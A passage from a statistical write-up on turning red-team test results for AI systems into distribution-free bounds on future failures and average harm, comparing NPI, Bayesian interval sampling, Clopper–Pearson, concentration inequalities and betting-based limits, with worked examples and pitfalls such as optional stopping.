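where the sum runs from j = 1 to t and C(s + r(0), s) counts as zero. The subtraction prevents the formula from counting an ordering twice. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the number falls outside R.

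A shortcut gives the bounds on the probability of at least one failure in future uses. Among trials and future uses combined, no use has to fail if the s worst values all belong to trials, and no use can fail if the s + 1 worst values all belong to trials. Suppose one of 300 trials failed and there will be 100 future uses. The worst value belongs to a trial with probability 300/400, so the lower probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The two worst values both belong to trials with probability (300/400) × (299/399) = 0.562, so the upper probability is 1 − 0.562, or about 0.44.

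| Failures in 300 trials | Next use fails | At least one failure in 100 uses | At least one failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.33% | 0 to 25% | 0 to 97.1% |
| 1 | 0.33% to 0.66% | 25% to 43.8% | 97.1% to 99.92% |
| 2 | 0.66% to 1.00% | 43.8% to 57.9% | 99.92% to 99.998% |

In each column, the range in one row starts where the range in the row above it ends. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner point out in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Bernoulli quantities* that this holds for every such event. A single failure in the test therefore has a large effect on the forecast, because what was the worst case after a clean test becomes the best case.

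Putting the observed rate of 1/300 straight into the binomial formula puts the chance of no failures in 10,000 uses at about three in a quadrillion, while NPI gives a range of 0.08% to 2.9%. The binomial result is far lower because it assumes the rate is known exactly, when the only evidence for it is one failure in 300 trials.

Coolen and Utkin's *Imprecise Reliability* gives an example with real data. Of 400 pumps in eight American nuclear reactors, 394 ran normally throughout 1972 and six did not. If operators replace the pumps every year and conditions stay similar, the probability that none of the next year's 400 pumps fails is between 0.8% and 1.5%, and the probability that exactly six fail is between 5.7% and 22.7%. Coolen and Utkin recommend basing decisions on the pessimistic bound, which for an accident is the upper probability.

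### Why the bounds spread apart

The imprecision comes from the gap that contains the cut-off. A future value that lands there could be a pass or a failure, and more uses make it more likely that at least one does. After n trials without a failure, the chance that at least one of m future values lands there is m/(n + m), which is also the imprecision. More trials make landing in the gap less likely. Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, describes both effects as tendencies, and there are exceptions. After one failure in 300 trials, the imprecision for at least one further failure is 0.3 percentage points for the next use, 19 points for 100 uses and 25 points for 300. It then falls to 3 points for 10,000 uses, because a failure is nearly certain by then wherever the cut-off lies.

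Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner's comparison of 12 hospitals shows the same pattern. The data are deaths after heart operations on babies, and one hospital had lost 43 of 181 patients, the highest proportion of the 12. If every hospital did ten more operations, the probability that this one would have the most deaths would be between 17.7% and 19.7%. With 50 more each, it would be between 42.6% and 48.2%. For the hospital with the lowest death rate, the bounds moved closer together.

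### A lower bound of zero

After a clean test, a developer could truthfully report that the lower probability of failure in the next million uses is 0. This is not evidence of safety, because the lower probability would also be 0 after a single clean trial.

Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner suggest reading the lower probability of an event as the strength of the evidence for it. On that reading, a lower probability of zero for failure means that the trials supplied no evidence that the system can fail. The strength of the evidence that it will not fail in the next m uses is the lower probability of a clean run, which is n/(n + m) after n clean trials. This value does depend on how much the team tested. For the next 100 uses, it is 75% after 300 clean trials and 2.9% after three. For the next million uses, it is 0.03% even after 300.

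Zero is still a reasonable lower bound, since no number of passes can rule out a system that never fails. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner mention one uninteresting way this can happen, which is that failure is defined by something unrelated to how the system works. A red team whose grader can't recognise a certain kind of harm will record no failures of that kind, and neither will any later test that uses the same grader.

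### Zero-failure testing in engineering

Engineers who build safety-critical systems have worked on this problem for decades. Under the usual rule, which Rahrouh (2005) describes in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a system goes into service only after a test with no failures. If the system fails during the test, the engineers redesign it and may have to start testing over.

Restarting the test count after a redesign is right because results from before the redesign need not be exchangeable with results from after it. But developers who restart repeatedly can deceive themselves. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and the developer's fixes do nothing. Each new run of 300 trials has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten is about 40%. A developer who reports only that run and applies m/(n + m) to it will be far too optimistic.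 Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

Safety assessments often require a single failure rate. Coolen (2006), in *On probabilistic safety assessment in the case of zero failures*, found that the upper estimate of this rate depends on the length of the future period being assessed as well as the length of the clean record. The same is true for separate trials. After 300 clean trials, the constant rate that would reproduce NPI's upper probability is 0.33% for one use, 0.23% for 300 uses, 0.035% for 10,000 and 0.0008% for a million. The rate falls because the upper probability allows for many possible rates and no single rate can match it over every period, not because the system has become safer. Coolen recommends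 forecasting future failures directly, which seems right for AI systems too, because a developer who quoted 0.0008% as "the failure rate" would badly understate the risk to the next user.

Developers rarely know how many times a system will be used. *Non-parametric predictive reliability demonstration for failure-free periods* (Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, 2005), which calculates how many clean tests a system needs, reports that a known number of future tasks is the worst case. Suppose a system will get either 50 or 150 uses, with equal probability. After 300 clean trials, the upper probability of a failure averages 23.8%, compared with 25% for exactly 100 uses. A developer who knows only the expected number of uses can therefore put it in the formula and get a slightly cautious bound, provided that the number of uses is unrelated to how failure-prone the system is.

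Bayesian methods can reproduce these numbers for events such as "at least one failure". A prior equivalent to one imaginary failure gives NPI's upper probability, and a prior equivalent to one imaginary pass gives its lower probability. Other priors that statisticians consider uninformative give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, which counts as half a failure and half a pass, puts the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses after 300 clean trials at 13.4%, a little over half of NPI's upper probability. Rahrouh found that the number of tests required is very sensitive to the choice of prior, and a test with no failures gives little basis for choosing one. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner (2006), in *On Zero-Failure Testing for Bayesian High-Reliability Demonstration*, advise against relying heavily on assumptions that the data cannot justify.

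In aviation, testing falls far short of the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. Reaching an upper probability of 10% with NPI would require nine times as many failure-free test hours as the fleet flies in that period. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available at the time could validate complex software to such levels, and they attributed this to a shortage of information, which better models cannot fix.

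### NPI and red-team data

A search of preprints found no study that applies NPI to red-team results. The closest match, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), also reports lower and upper bounds, but gets them by varying the prior in a Bayesian model of how reliable a language model is in different domains. It therefore depends on a parametric family, which NPI does not need.

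In published figures, Claude 2 had four harmful results in 328 trials, each consisting of one prompt and its five answers. The probability that the next prompt of the same kind produces a harmful result is therefore between 1.2% and 1.5%. For another 328 such prompts, the probability of at least one harmful result is between 93.8% and 96.9%.

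## How can the failure rate or average harm be bounded when only the range of scores is known?

NPI forecasts future trials, but a red team usually has to estimate how often the system fails in the long run or how harmful its answers are on average. *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (Tindemans and Strbac, 2013) presents a method for both, developed during work on blackouts in electricity grids. The method needs only independent observations and an interval that contains every possible value. For the 19 severity scores in the earlier example (0.01 to 0.18 in steps of 0.01, plus one of 0.29), it puts the long-run average severity between 0.07 and 0.27 at the 95% level.

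### Random weights on the gaps

Tindemans and Strbac considered NPI but found it less suitable because it predicts successive observations, whereas they wanted an efficient algorithm for estimating the fixed distribution behind all of them.

For example, under NPI the next score has a 5% probability of landing in the top gap, above 0.29, but the true share of the system's answers scoring above 0.29 could be 1% or 15%.

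The robust posterior keeps the n + 1 gaps but gives them random weights W₁, …, Wₙ₊₁, which stand for the unknown shares of the distribution. Every set of positive weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely. This is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, or Dir(1, …, 1). To draw from it, a computer generates n + 1 independent exponential random numbers and divides each by their total.

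Each weight averages 1/(n + 1), the figure NPI uses, but a single weight can be far from that average. With 19 scores, the weight on the top gap exceeds w with probability (1 − w)^19, so it has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10% and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 17.6%.

The 13.5% matches the probability given earlier that a system exceeding 0.4 in 10% of trials produces 19 scores below 0.4, so the random weights allow for such a system.

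As in NPI, each weight can lie anywhere within its gap, so the robust posterior can't distinguish a slightly worse answer from a catastrophic one.

### A starting point that rules nothing out

The random weights come from a Bayesian model called the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions. It has two ingredients: a guess at the distribution, and a strength s, which makes the guess count for as much as s observations. After n scores, the expected distribution is a weighted average of the two:

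s/(n + s) × guess + n/(n + s) × observed scores.

Choosing the guess is difficult. Tindemans and Strbac avoid having to choose by allowing every distribution on the bounding interval. The two most extreme distributions put all the probability at the bottom of the interval or all of it at the top. Their cumulative curves, which show the share of scores at or below each point, form a "probability box", and every other distribution's curve runs between them. This box is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no distribution on the interval.

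Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability*, point out that an analyst who admits every possible prior cannot learn from the data, because the set of posteriors is as wide as the set of priors. Some priors in the set are so strong that a million passes would hardly change them. Both methods avoid this by leaving the prior guess free but fixing its strength, s. However bad the guess is, its weight in the result is s/(n + s), which shrinks as the number of scores, n, grows.

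The methods differ in what the posterior contains. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process always put their probability at separate points, even when the prior guess is smooth. Tindemans and Strbac therefore use the box itself, with its edges randomly distorted, as the posterior. It includes every curve that fits inside the box, including smooth ones.

### Why the imaginary score must count for at least one

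The only real choice left is the value of s. Just below the i-th lowest score, the upper edge of the box has an average height of (i − 1 + s)/(n + s). At the score itself, the lower edge has an average height of i/(n + s). If s is less than 1, the first height is smaller than the second, so every curve inside the box has to jump at that score, by an average of (1 − s)/(n + s). This jump means that a fixed share of all future answers will get exactly the same score, which makes no sense on a continuous scale.

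At s = 1, the edges meet and the forced jump disappears. Tindemans and Strbac prove that the posterior is compatible with continuous distributions only if s is at least 1. They choose s = 1 because it is the allowed value at which the posterior updates fastest. The prior is then equivalent to one imaginary score that could be anywhere in the range.

At s = 0 the imaginary score drops out, and the method becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. It puts random weights on the observed scores only, so any score not yet observed gets probability zero. Benavoli and colleagues recount that Rubin recognized the problem with giving zero probability to exceeding the highest observed score, when about 1/(n + 1) would be reasonable. After 300 passes and no failures, for example, its estimate of the failure rate is exactly 0, with no uncertainty.

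A value of s between 0 and 1 can make the upper limit too low too often, even for pass/fail trials, where jumps are natural. With s = 0.5, 300 passes would give a two-sided 95% interval with an upper limit of 0.83%. But a system that fails 0.9% of the time would have a 6.6% chance of passing all 300 trials and getting this limit, which is below its true failure rate. The permitted chance of such an error is 2.5%. With s = 1 the limit rises to 1.22%, which meets the requirement. With s = 2 it would be 1.84%, which is higher than necessary.

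### Bayesian interval sampling

The algorithm for computing the limits, Bayesian interval sampling, is short.

1. Sort the n scores and add the two ends of the bounding interval. This gives n + 1 gaps.
2. Draw n + 1 weights from Dir(1, …, 1).
3. Put each weight at the lower end of its gap and compute the quantity of interest, such as the mean.
4. Put the same weights at the upper ends of the gaps and compute the quantity again.
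5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. For a 95% interval, Tindemans and Strbac suggest 2,000 repetitions.
6. Report the 2.5th percentile of the results from step 3 and the 97.5th percentile of the results from step 4.

For the mean, step 3 computes Σ Wᵢx(i−1) and step 4 computes Σ Wᵢx(i), with sums from i = 1 to n + 1. (The printed algorithm also divides each sum by n + 1. That must be a slip, because the weights already add up to 1 and the paper's equation for the posterior contains no such factor.)

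Suppose a sample has only two scores, 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They divide the scale into three gaps, from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. If the first draw gives these gaps weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the lower mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the upper mean is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.34. The next draw of weights produces another pair of means.

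Each pass through the loop amounts to two Bayesian bootstraps, one with an extra score at the bottom of the range and one with an extra score at the top. Because both use the same weights, the lower result can never exceed the upper one.

The 19 severity scores sum to 2.0. Adding a score of 0 and dividing by 20 gives an expected lower mean of 0.10, and adding a score of 1 gives an expected upper mean of 0.15. These are averages over all possible weights. The 95% interval is wider, from 0.07 to 0.27, because it also accounts for how the mean varies with the weights.

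Student's t interval, the usual textbook interval for a mean, runs from 0.07 to 0.14 for the same scores. The two lower limits almost coincide, so nearly all the extra caution is at the top. A formula in Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, leads to a shortcut that shows where it comes from. On a scale from 0 to 1,

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) × G,

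where G is the geometric mean of the values 1 − xᵢ. The shortcut is exact when no score exceeds the limit, and otherwise errs on the high side. Here 0.025^(1/19) is 0.824 and G is 0.892, so the limit is 0.265. (One score, 0.29, is above that, but the error is negligible.) If all 19 scores had been 0, G would be 1 and the limit would still be 0.176. About two-thirds of the upper limit is therefore due to the small number of trials and not to anything the system did.

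The algorithm works for any quantity that cannot fall when scores rise. That includes percentiles and the average of the worst 5% of answers, but not the variance, since raising a low score can bring the scores closer together. From the 19 scores, the 95% limits on the median are 0.05 and 0.15.

### When the scale has no upper end

The expected upper mean rises with the ceiling of the scale, even when the scores stay the same. For the 19 low scores, a ceiling of c gives an expected upper mean of (2 + c)/20, which is 0.15 when c is 1, 0.6 when c is 10 and about 50 when c is 1,000.

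If there is no ceiling, the upper mean is infinite in every draw, because the top gap always receives some positive weight and step 4 moves that weight to the gap's upper end, which is at infinity. For this reason, Tindemans and Strbac found a finite interval for the median but none for the mean in their example, where the range had a floor of zero and no ceiling.

No method can avoid this infinite upper limit without a further assumption, so it is not a defect of the algorithm. Suppose a red team measures harm as financial loss, with no maximum. Take any system and change one answer in ten million so that it causes a loss of a trillion dollars. A test of 300 trials would almost certainly give the same results as before, yet the average loss per answer would be $100,000 higher. An upper limit that held for both systems would have to allow for that increase, and for any larger one, because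 losses have no maximum. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, say that a useful upper limit requires some assumption, such as a known range or a finite variance. Extreme value theory instead assumes something about the shape of the tail.

A lower limit on average harm requires only a known minimum score, which harm scores naturally have. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), distribution-free lower limits for the mean of nonnegative quantities have a long history.

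A red team should choose the score ceiling before testing, based on the highest score the grader's scale allows. Lowering the ceiling to 0.3 because no score exceeded 0.29 would remove most of the gap between the highest observed score and the original ceiling, which is where the unobserved failures would be. A ceiling set too high is safe but makes the interval wider.

The maximum score also affects how well the average reflects actual harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, one answer with the maximum score counts as much as 100 answers that score 0.01. If the worst possible answer could do a million times more damage than a mildly harmful one, an average severity of 0.02 can fail to reflect most of the danger.

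### Pass/fail trials and the Clopper–Pearson interval

If each failure scores 1 and each pass scores 0, the mean score is the failure rate p. When n trials produce k failures, sorting the scores and adding the endpoints 0 and 1 gives n + 1 gaps between neighboring values. The gap between the last 0 and the first 1 has width 1. The other gaps, n − k between 0s and k between 1s, have width 0.

The lower mean is the total weight of the k gaps at 1. The upper mean adds the weight of the wide gap, which makes k + 1. The sum of j of the n + 1 Dirichlet weights follows a distribution called Beta(j, n + 1 − j), so

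lower failure rate ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1),
upper failure rate ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k).

The probability that the upper rate exceeds a value p equals the probability of k or fewer failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability p. The upper rate's 97.5th percentile is therefore the p at which that probability is 2.5%, which is how Clopper and Pearson define their upper limit. A matching identity for the lower rate, which is always 0 when k = 0, gives the lower limit.

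The means of the two distributions are k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1), the NPI bounds for the next trial. Averaging over these distributions also gives NPI's bounds for longer forecasts. After 300 passes, for example, averaging (1 − p)^m over Beta(1, 300) gives 300/(300 + m), which is NPI's lower probability that the next m uses all pass. NPI's forecasts are therefore averages over the same two distributions whose outer percentiles give the exact confidence interval.

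| Result | NPI bounds on the next trial | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 300 | 0 to 0.33% | 0 to 1.22% |
| 1 failure in 300 | 0.33% to 0.66% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
| 4 failures in 328 (Claude 2's prompts) | 1.2% to 1.5% | 0.33% to 3.09% |

A red team with only passes and fails therefore gains nothing from Bayesian interval sampling, because it can already use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. The method also adds nothing when all 300 answers receive a severity score of 0, since the limit on average severity is again 0.0122.

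The method becomes useful when scores fall between the extremes, as they do when a team samples several answers to each prompt. Suppose a team draws 300 prompts and samples five answers to each. Ten of the prompts produce one harmful answer and the other 290 produce none. The team wants to bound how often a user who sends a fresh prompt of this kind would receive a harmful answer. Counting ten failures in 300 prompts gives an upper limit of 6.0%, but that limit applies to the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer in five. Counting ten failures in 1,500 answers gives 1.2%, which is probably too low because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

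Bayesian interval sampling can treat each prompt as a trial and score it by the fraction of its five answers that are harmful. Ten prompts score 0.2 and the rest score 0, which gives an upper limit of 1.95% on the average fraction. The calculation requires the prompts to be independent of each other, but not the five answers to the same prompt.

For Claude 2, the upper limit depends heavily on the missing count of harmful answers. It would be 1.4% if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer out of five, and 3.1% if all five answers were harmful each time.

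### Simulated coverage

Tindemans and Strbac tested the reliability of their limits by drawing 50 observations from a known distribution, computing a 95% interval for the mean, and checking whether it contained the true value. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of two distributions. The first was a log-normal distribution cut off at 50, which is skewed with a long upper tail. The second was the same except that 1% of observations took the maximum value of 50. They gave their method a bounding interval of 0 to 50 and compared its results with those of Student's t and the ordinary bootstrap.

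| True distribution | Method | Intervals containing the true mean | Median lower and upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal (mean 1.65) | Student's t | 90.3% | 1.08 to 2.12 |
| | Bootstrap | 90.1% | 1.15 to 2.14 |
| | Bayesian interval sampling | 98.7% | 1.17 to 5.10 |
| Log-normal with rare extremes (mean 2.13) | Student's t | 68.9% | 0.98 to 2.60 |
| | Bootstrap | 70.0% | 1.20 to 2.64 |
| | Bayesian interval sampling | 98.8% | 1.26 to 5.42 |

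The second distribution is the closer match to red-teaming. A sample of fifty observations includes no extreme value 60.5% of the time. Such a sample looks like an ordinary log-normal one, and the typical upper limit from Student's t is then about 2.12, just below the true mean. The interval misses the true mean in roughly half of these cases, which accounts for nearly all of the 31% of intervals that failed. The bootstrap is also unreliable when the sample includes no extreme value.

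Bayesian interval sampling avoids these misses by always allowing for a value of 50, but this makes its upper limit much higher. On the first distribution, the distance between its median limits is almost four times that of Student's t. Most of the excess comes from the ceiling, because the 97.5th percentile of the top gap's weight is 7.1%, and 7.1% of 50 is 3.6. A ceiling of 500 would have given an upper limit of nearly 40 from the same data. Tindemans and Strbac admit that the intervals can be "dishearteningly large" and accept that narrower methods may be justified when the distribution is well behaved, but a red team seldom knows that it is.

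Student's t does even worse when failures are very rare. In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) calculated its coverage exactly for trials with three possible scores, 0, 0.5 and 1, over a grid of 3,321 distributions. With 30 trials, the 95% t interval contained the true mean only 31.4% of the time in the worst case. You would get that coverage if one answer in 80 scored differently and the rest all scored the same, because 30 trials would then give identical scores 68.6% of the time, shrinking the interval to a single point that misses the true mean.

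### Gaffke's conjecture and its proof

Simulating two distributions can't show that the limits hold for every distribution. That question has a separate history, because other statisticians derived the same upper limit for a mean by a different method.

This approach starts with a significance test from Gaffke's *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* (2005). The hypothesis is that a nonnegative quantity has a mean of at most 1. Given observations z₁, …, zₙ and random weights D₀, …, Dₙ drawn from Dir(1, …, 1), the test computes K, the probability that Σ zᵢDᵢ is at most 1. A small K is evidence that the mean is greater than 1. Gaffke conjectured that if the mean is at most 1, the probability that K is α or less is at most α.

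To turn this into an upper limit on average severity, test each candidate value θ by setting zᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)/(1 − θ). If the true average is θ or higher, zᵢ has a mean of at most 1, as the test requires. Since the weights add up to 1, a little algebra shows that Σ zᵢDᵢ is at most 1 exactly when

D₀ + Σ xᵢDᵢ ≥ θ.

The left-hand side is the upper mean in step 4 of Bayesian interval sampling, with one random weight on the ceiling and the others on the observed scores. The test rejects θ when no more than 2.5% of these upper means are at least θ, so the values it does not reject extend up to the 97.5th percentile, which is the upper limit in step 6. The same argument with the scale reversed shows that the lower limits match.

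In *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) independently rediscovered Gaffke's upper limit. Their construction draws random heights for the cumulative distribution at the observed scores and assigns the probability between scores to the highest values possible. They conjectured that the limit holds for all distributions on a bounded range and proved it for pass/fail scores, which seemed the case most likely to violate it. For example, a system that fails half the time passes four trials in a row with probability 6.25%, so a valid 95% upper limit after four passes must be at least 50%, and this one is 52.7%. In 2021, Phan and colleagues still listed the limit among those that perform well but have not been proved valid.

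In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Ming and colleagues explain that, for scores between 0 and 1, the two-sided interval therefore contains the true mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution and however few the trials. Bayesian interval sampling, though designed as a Bayesian method, now has the same guarantee for means as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

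The theorem covers only means, but a simple counting argument can bound a percentile. For example, the true median can exceed the 15th lowest of 19 scores only if at least 15 scores fall below the median, which has a probability of about 1%. Neither argument applies directly to the average of the worst 5% of answers, so the 95% remains a Bayesian statement there.

The guarantee also assumes exact percentiles, which random draws only approximate. After 300 passes, 2,000 draws give an upper limit of 1.22% with a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points. Learned-Miller and Thomas recommend 10,000 draws and warn that coverage may still fall slightly short. For scores that take a few known values, such as steps of 0.1, Abraham has released software that computes both limits without simulation in under a millisecond.

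### What the guarantee requires of a red team

The proof assumes that trials are independent, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability NPI requires. It therefore doesn't cover adaptive attacks or a team that counts five answers to one prompt as five trials.

The trials must all have the same mean, though their distributions can differ. This is a problem for teams that test by quota. A team might run 50 prompts in each of six categories of harm, for example, and the system might be much weaker in some categories than in others. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that when means differ, the theorem guarantees only that the lower limit will rarely exceed the largest mean. Reversing the scale turns this into a guarantee that the upper limit will rarely fall below the smallest mean. That guarantee is nearly useless for a safety claim, because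 the smallest mean belongs to the category where the system does best.

A team that plans ahead can easily fix this by picking a category at random for each trial and then drawing a prompt from that category. Every trial then has the same distribution, and the interval applies to the average over categories, weighted by the proportions the team chose. Alternatively, the team can compute a separate interval for each category. Fifty passes in one category give an upper limit of 7.1%, compared with 1.22% for 300 passes overall.

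## Do other distribution-free methods give tighter bounds?

After 300 clean pass/fail trials, no valid method can report a 95% upper limit below the exact 0.99%, because any system with a lower failure rate passes all 300 more than 5% of the time. Other methods can still be useful, because they handle graded scores or let a team stop testing whenever it likes. But some of them pay heavily for their generality, with limits as high as 7.1% for the same clean test. (All limits here are one-sided unless stated otherwise.)

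### Three general inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the simplest. If n trials are independent and every score lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α,

true mean ≤ average score + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The margin is the same whether the system scores well or badly. For α = 5% and n = 300, it is √(2.996/600), or 7.1 percentage points.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, under the same assumptions, applies this margin to the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − α, the true share of scores at or below x is no more than √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) below the observed share, simultaneously for every x. In 1969, T. W. Anderson showed how to turn such a band into an upper limit on the mean. With 300 trials, this means changing the lowest 7.1% of the observed scores to 1 and computing the average. Phan and colleagues note that Anderson's limit is never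 higher than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels. When most trials in a pass/fail test pass, Anderson's limit with the DKW band equals Hoeffding's, because the scores changed to 1 are all zeros. The band is more useful for severity thresholds. After 300 trials, a team can look at its scores, pick any threshold, and say that the true share above it is at most 7.1 percentage points higher than the observed share.

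Both methods allow for the largest variance possible on the scale, 1/4, which occurs when half the scores are 0 and half are 1. A system that fails 1% of the time has a variance of about 0.01. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, therefore use the sample variance V, again for independent scores between 0 and 1:

true mean ≤ average score + √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

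After a clean test V is 0, so only the last term remains. It comes to 2.9%.

| Method | No failures in 300 | One failure in 300 | Average of the 19 severity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.39 |
| DKW band | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.38 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.9% | 4.1% | 0.63 |
| Clopper–Pearson (Bayesian interval sampling for the graded scores) | 0.99% | 1.57% | 0.24 |

Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of n, so reaching 0.99% would take about 15,000 clean trials. After clean tests, the empirical Bernstein limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, like the rule of three, but it is about 8.6/n, while the exact limit is about 3/n. Most of the difference comes from not knowing the variance. A sample without failures has zero variance, but the system's true variance may be higher, so the formula adds an allowance. With few trials, this allowance is larger than Hoeffding's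 whole margin, which is why the 19 severity scores get a limit of 0.63. For clean tests, empirical Bernstein becomes tighter than Hoeffding only at 52 trials.

Clopper–Pearson avoids these drawbacks because the failure rate p alone determines the distribution of pass/fail results. It can therefore use the exact probability of the observed result, which the general inequalities only bound. A team with pass/fail trials and a sample size fixed in advance has no reason to use another method.

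### Stopping at a convenient moment

The limits in the table assume that the results did not influence when testing stopped. Suppose a system fails exactly 1% of the time and a team wants to report a limit below 1%. Clopper–Pearson gives such a limit after no failures in 299 trials, one in 473, two in 628, three in 773 or four in 913. A team that chooses one of these sample sizes in advance has at most a 5% chance of reporting a limit that is too low. If it keeps testing and stops at whichever of the five results comes first, the chance is about 12%. With no cap on the number of trials, the team would be certain to get a limit below 1% eventually.

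This can happen without bad faith. After a failure at trial 280, testers may think it reasonable to collect more data and then stop after a run of passes.

One remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance. Mandap and colleagues, whose document screening can involve several inspections, divide the permitted error among the inspections before seeing any scores. A red team that plans five looks could allow a 1% error at each, which keeps the total at 5%. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 1.52% after 300 clean trials.

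### Betting against a failure rate

A method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, needs no schedule of looks. Pick a candidate failure rate p and imagine starting with £1. Before each trial, bet part of the money on a good result, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were p. If xᵢ is the score of trial i, the capital after t trials is

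(1 + λ₁(p − x₁)) × (1 + λ₂(p − x₂)) × … × (1 + λₜ(p − xₜ)),

where λᵢ sets the size of the bet. It can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − p) and can depend on earlier results, but not on xᵢ.

If the true rate is p, the game is fair and nobody can expect to leave it with more than £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler could stop at £20 and average more than £1. This bound is Ville's inequality, and it justifies rejecting p as soon as the capital reaches £20. The analyst plays one such game for every candidate rate, and the 95% upper limit is the point above which every rate has been rejected.

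Staking everything means setting λ to 1/(1 − p). A pass then multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − p), and a failure multiplies it by 0. After n passes the capital reaches £20 when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is the same equation that gives the exact limit. So 300 passes again give 0.99%, but this limit is valid whenever testing stops. During a clean run, looking early does not loosen the limit. For the limit to fall below a true rate of 1%, the system must pass its first 299 trials, and the chance of that is just under 5% however often the team looks.

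The first failure reduces the capital to zero, and later passes can't rebuild it, so the limit can't tighten any further. Rates already rejected stay rejected, because Ville's inequality holds at all trials simultaneously. If the first failure comes at trial 201, the limit stays at 1.49% however many passes follow, and if it comes at trial 1, the team never gets a limit.

Smaller stakes protect against this. If the team risks a fraction c of its capital on each trial, a failure multiplies its capital by 1 − c and a pass multiplies it by 1 + cp/(1 − p). The table shows the resulting limits after 300 trials.

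| Share of capital at risk | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% | depends on when it came | depends on when the first came |
| 90% | 1.10% | 1.95% | 3.63% |
| 75% | 1.32% | 1.93% | 3.15% |
| 50% | 1.97% | 2.42% | 3.33% |
| Clopper–Pearson, size fixed in advance | 0.99% | 1.57% | 2.56% |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping the share at 50% or 75%, and below the cap they adjust the stake to the variance seen so far. (In 300 trials with no failures, their formula gives a value above the cap at every trial.) For a red team that expects few failures, 75% looks like the better cap, since it gives lower limits than 50% in all three columns. With no failures or one, the limit here is about a third of a percentage point higher than Clopper–Pearson's because the team is free to stop. That seems reasonable for a team that monitors results continuously.

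Betting also requires less than independence. The limit holds if every trial has the same chance of failure given the earlier results, so a tester may choose prompts based on previous answers as long as that chance stays constant. If the chance varies, rejecting p rules out only that it was p or more at every trial. A red-teamer who improves with practice could therefore finish the test with a success rate well above the limit.

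Betting also doesn't protect a team that patches the system after a failure and starts again with a fresh £1. The team could plan for restarts by splitting the first £1 into ten pots of 10p, one for each attempt. Each pot would then have to grow 200-fold, which raises the limit after 300 clean trials to 1.75%.

Correcting for the number of attempts isn't enough if the team reuses the same prompts. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the changes that score better on a fixed benchmark. Later changes adapt to earlier scores, but standard corrections assume that nobody used the test items to design the system. The researchers therefore tell the agent only whether each change was accepted, and divide the permitted error among all possible histories of such decisions. In experiments in which a language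 model modified a classifier, the share of accepted changes that were not real improvements was up to 20.7% under other methods and 0% under theirs. A red team that uses fresh prompts after each patch avoids the adaptation problem, but still has to account for the number of attempts.

### Small samples of graded scores

Recent evidence favours Bayesian interval sampling when scores are graded and the number of trials is fixed. Its limits on a mean are the same as Gaffke's. Abraham compared two-sided 95% intervals for trials scored 0, 0.5 or 1, averaging their widths over the same grid of distributions on which Student's t failed.

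| Method | Average width, 10 trials | Average width, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Betting | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| DKW band | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Hoeffding | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.00 | 0.85 |

With ten trials, the empirical Bernstein interval always covers the whole scale and so says nothing.

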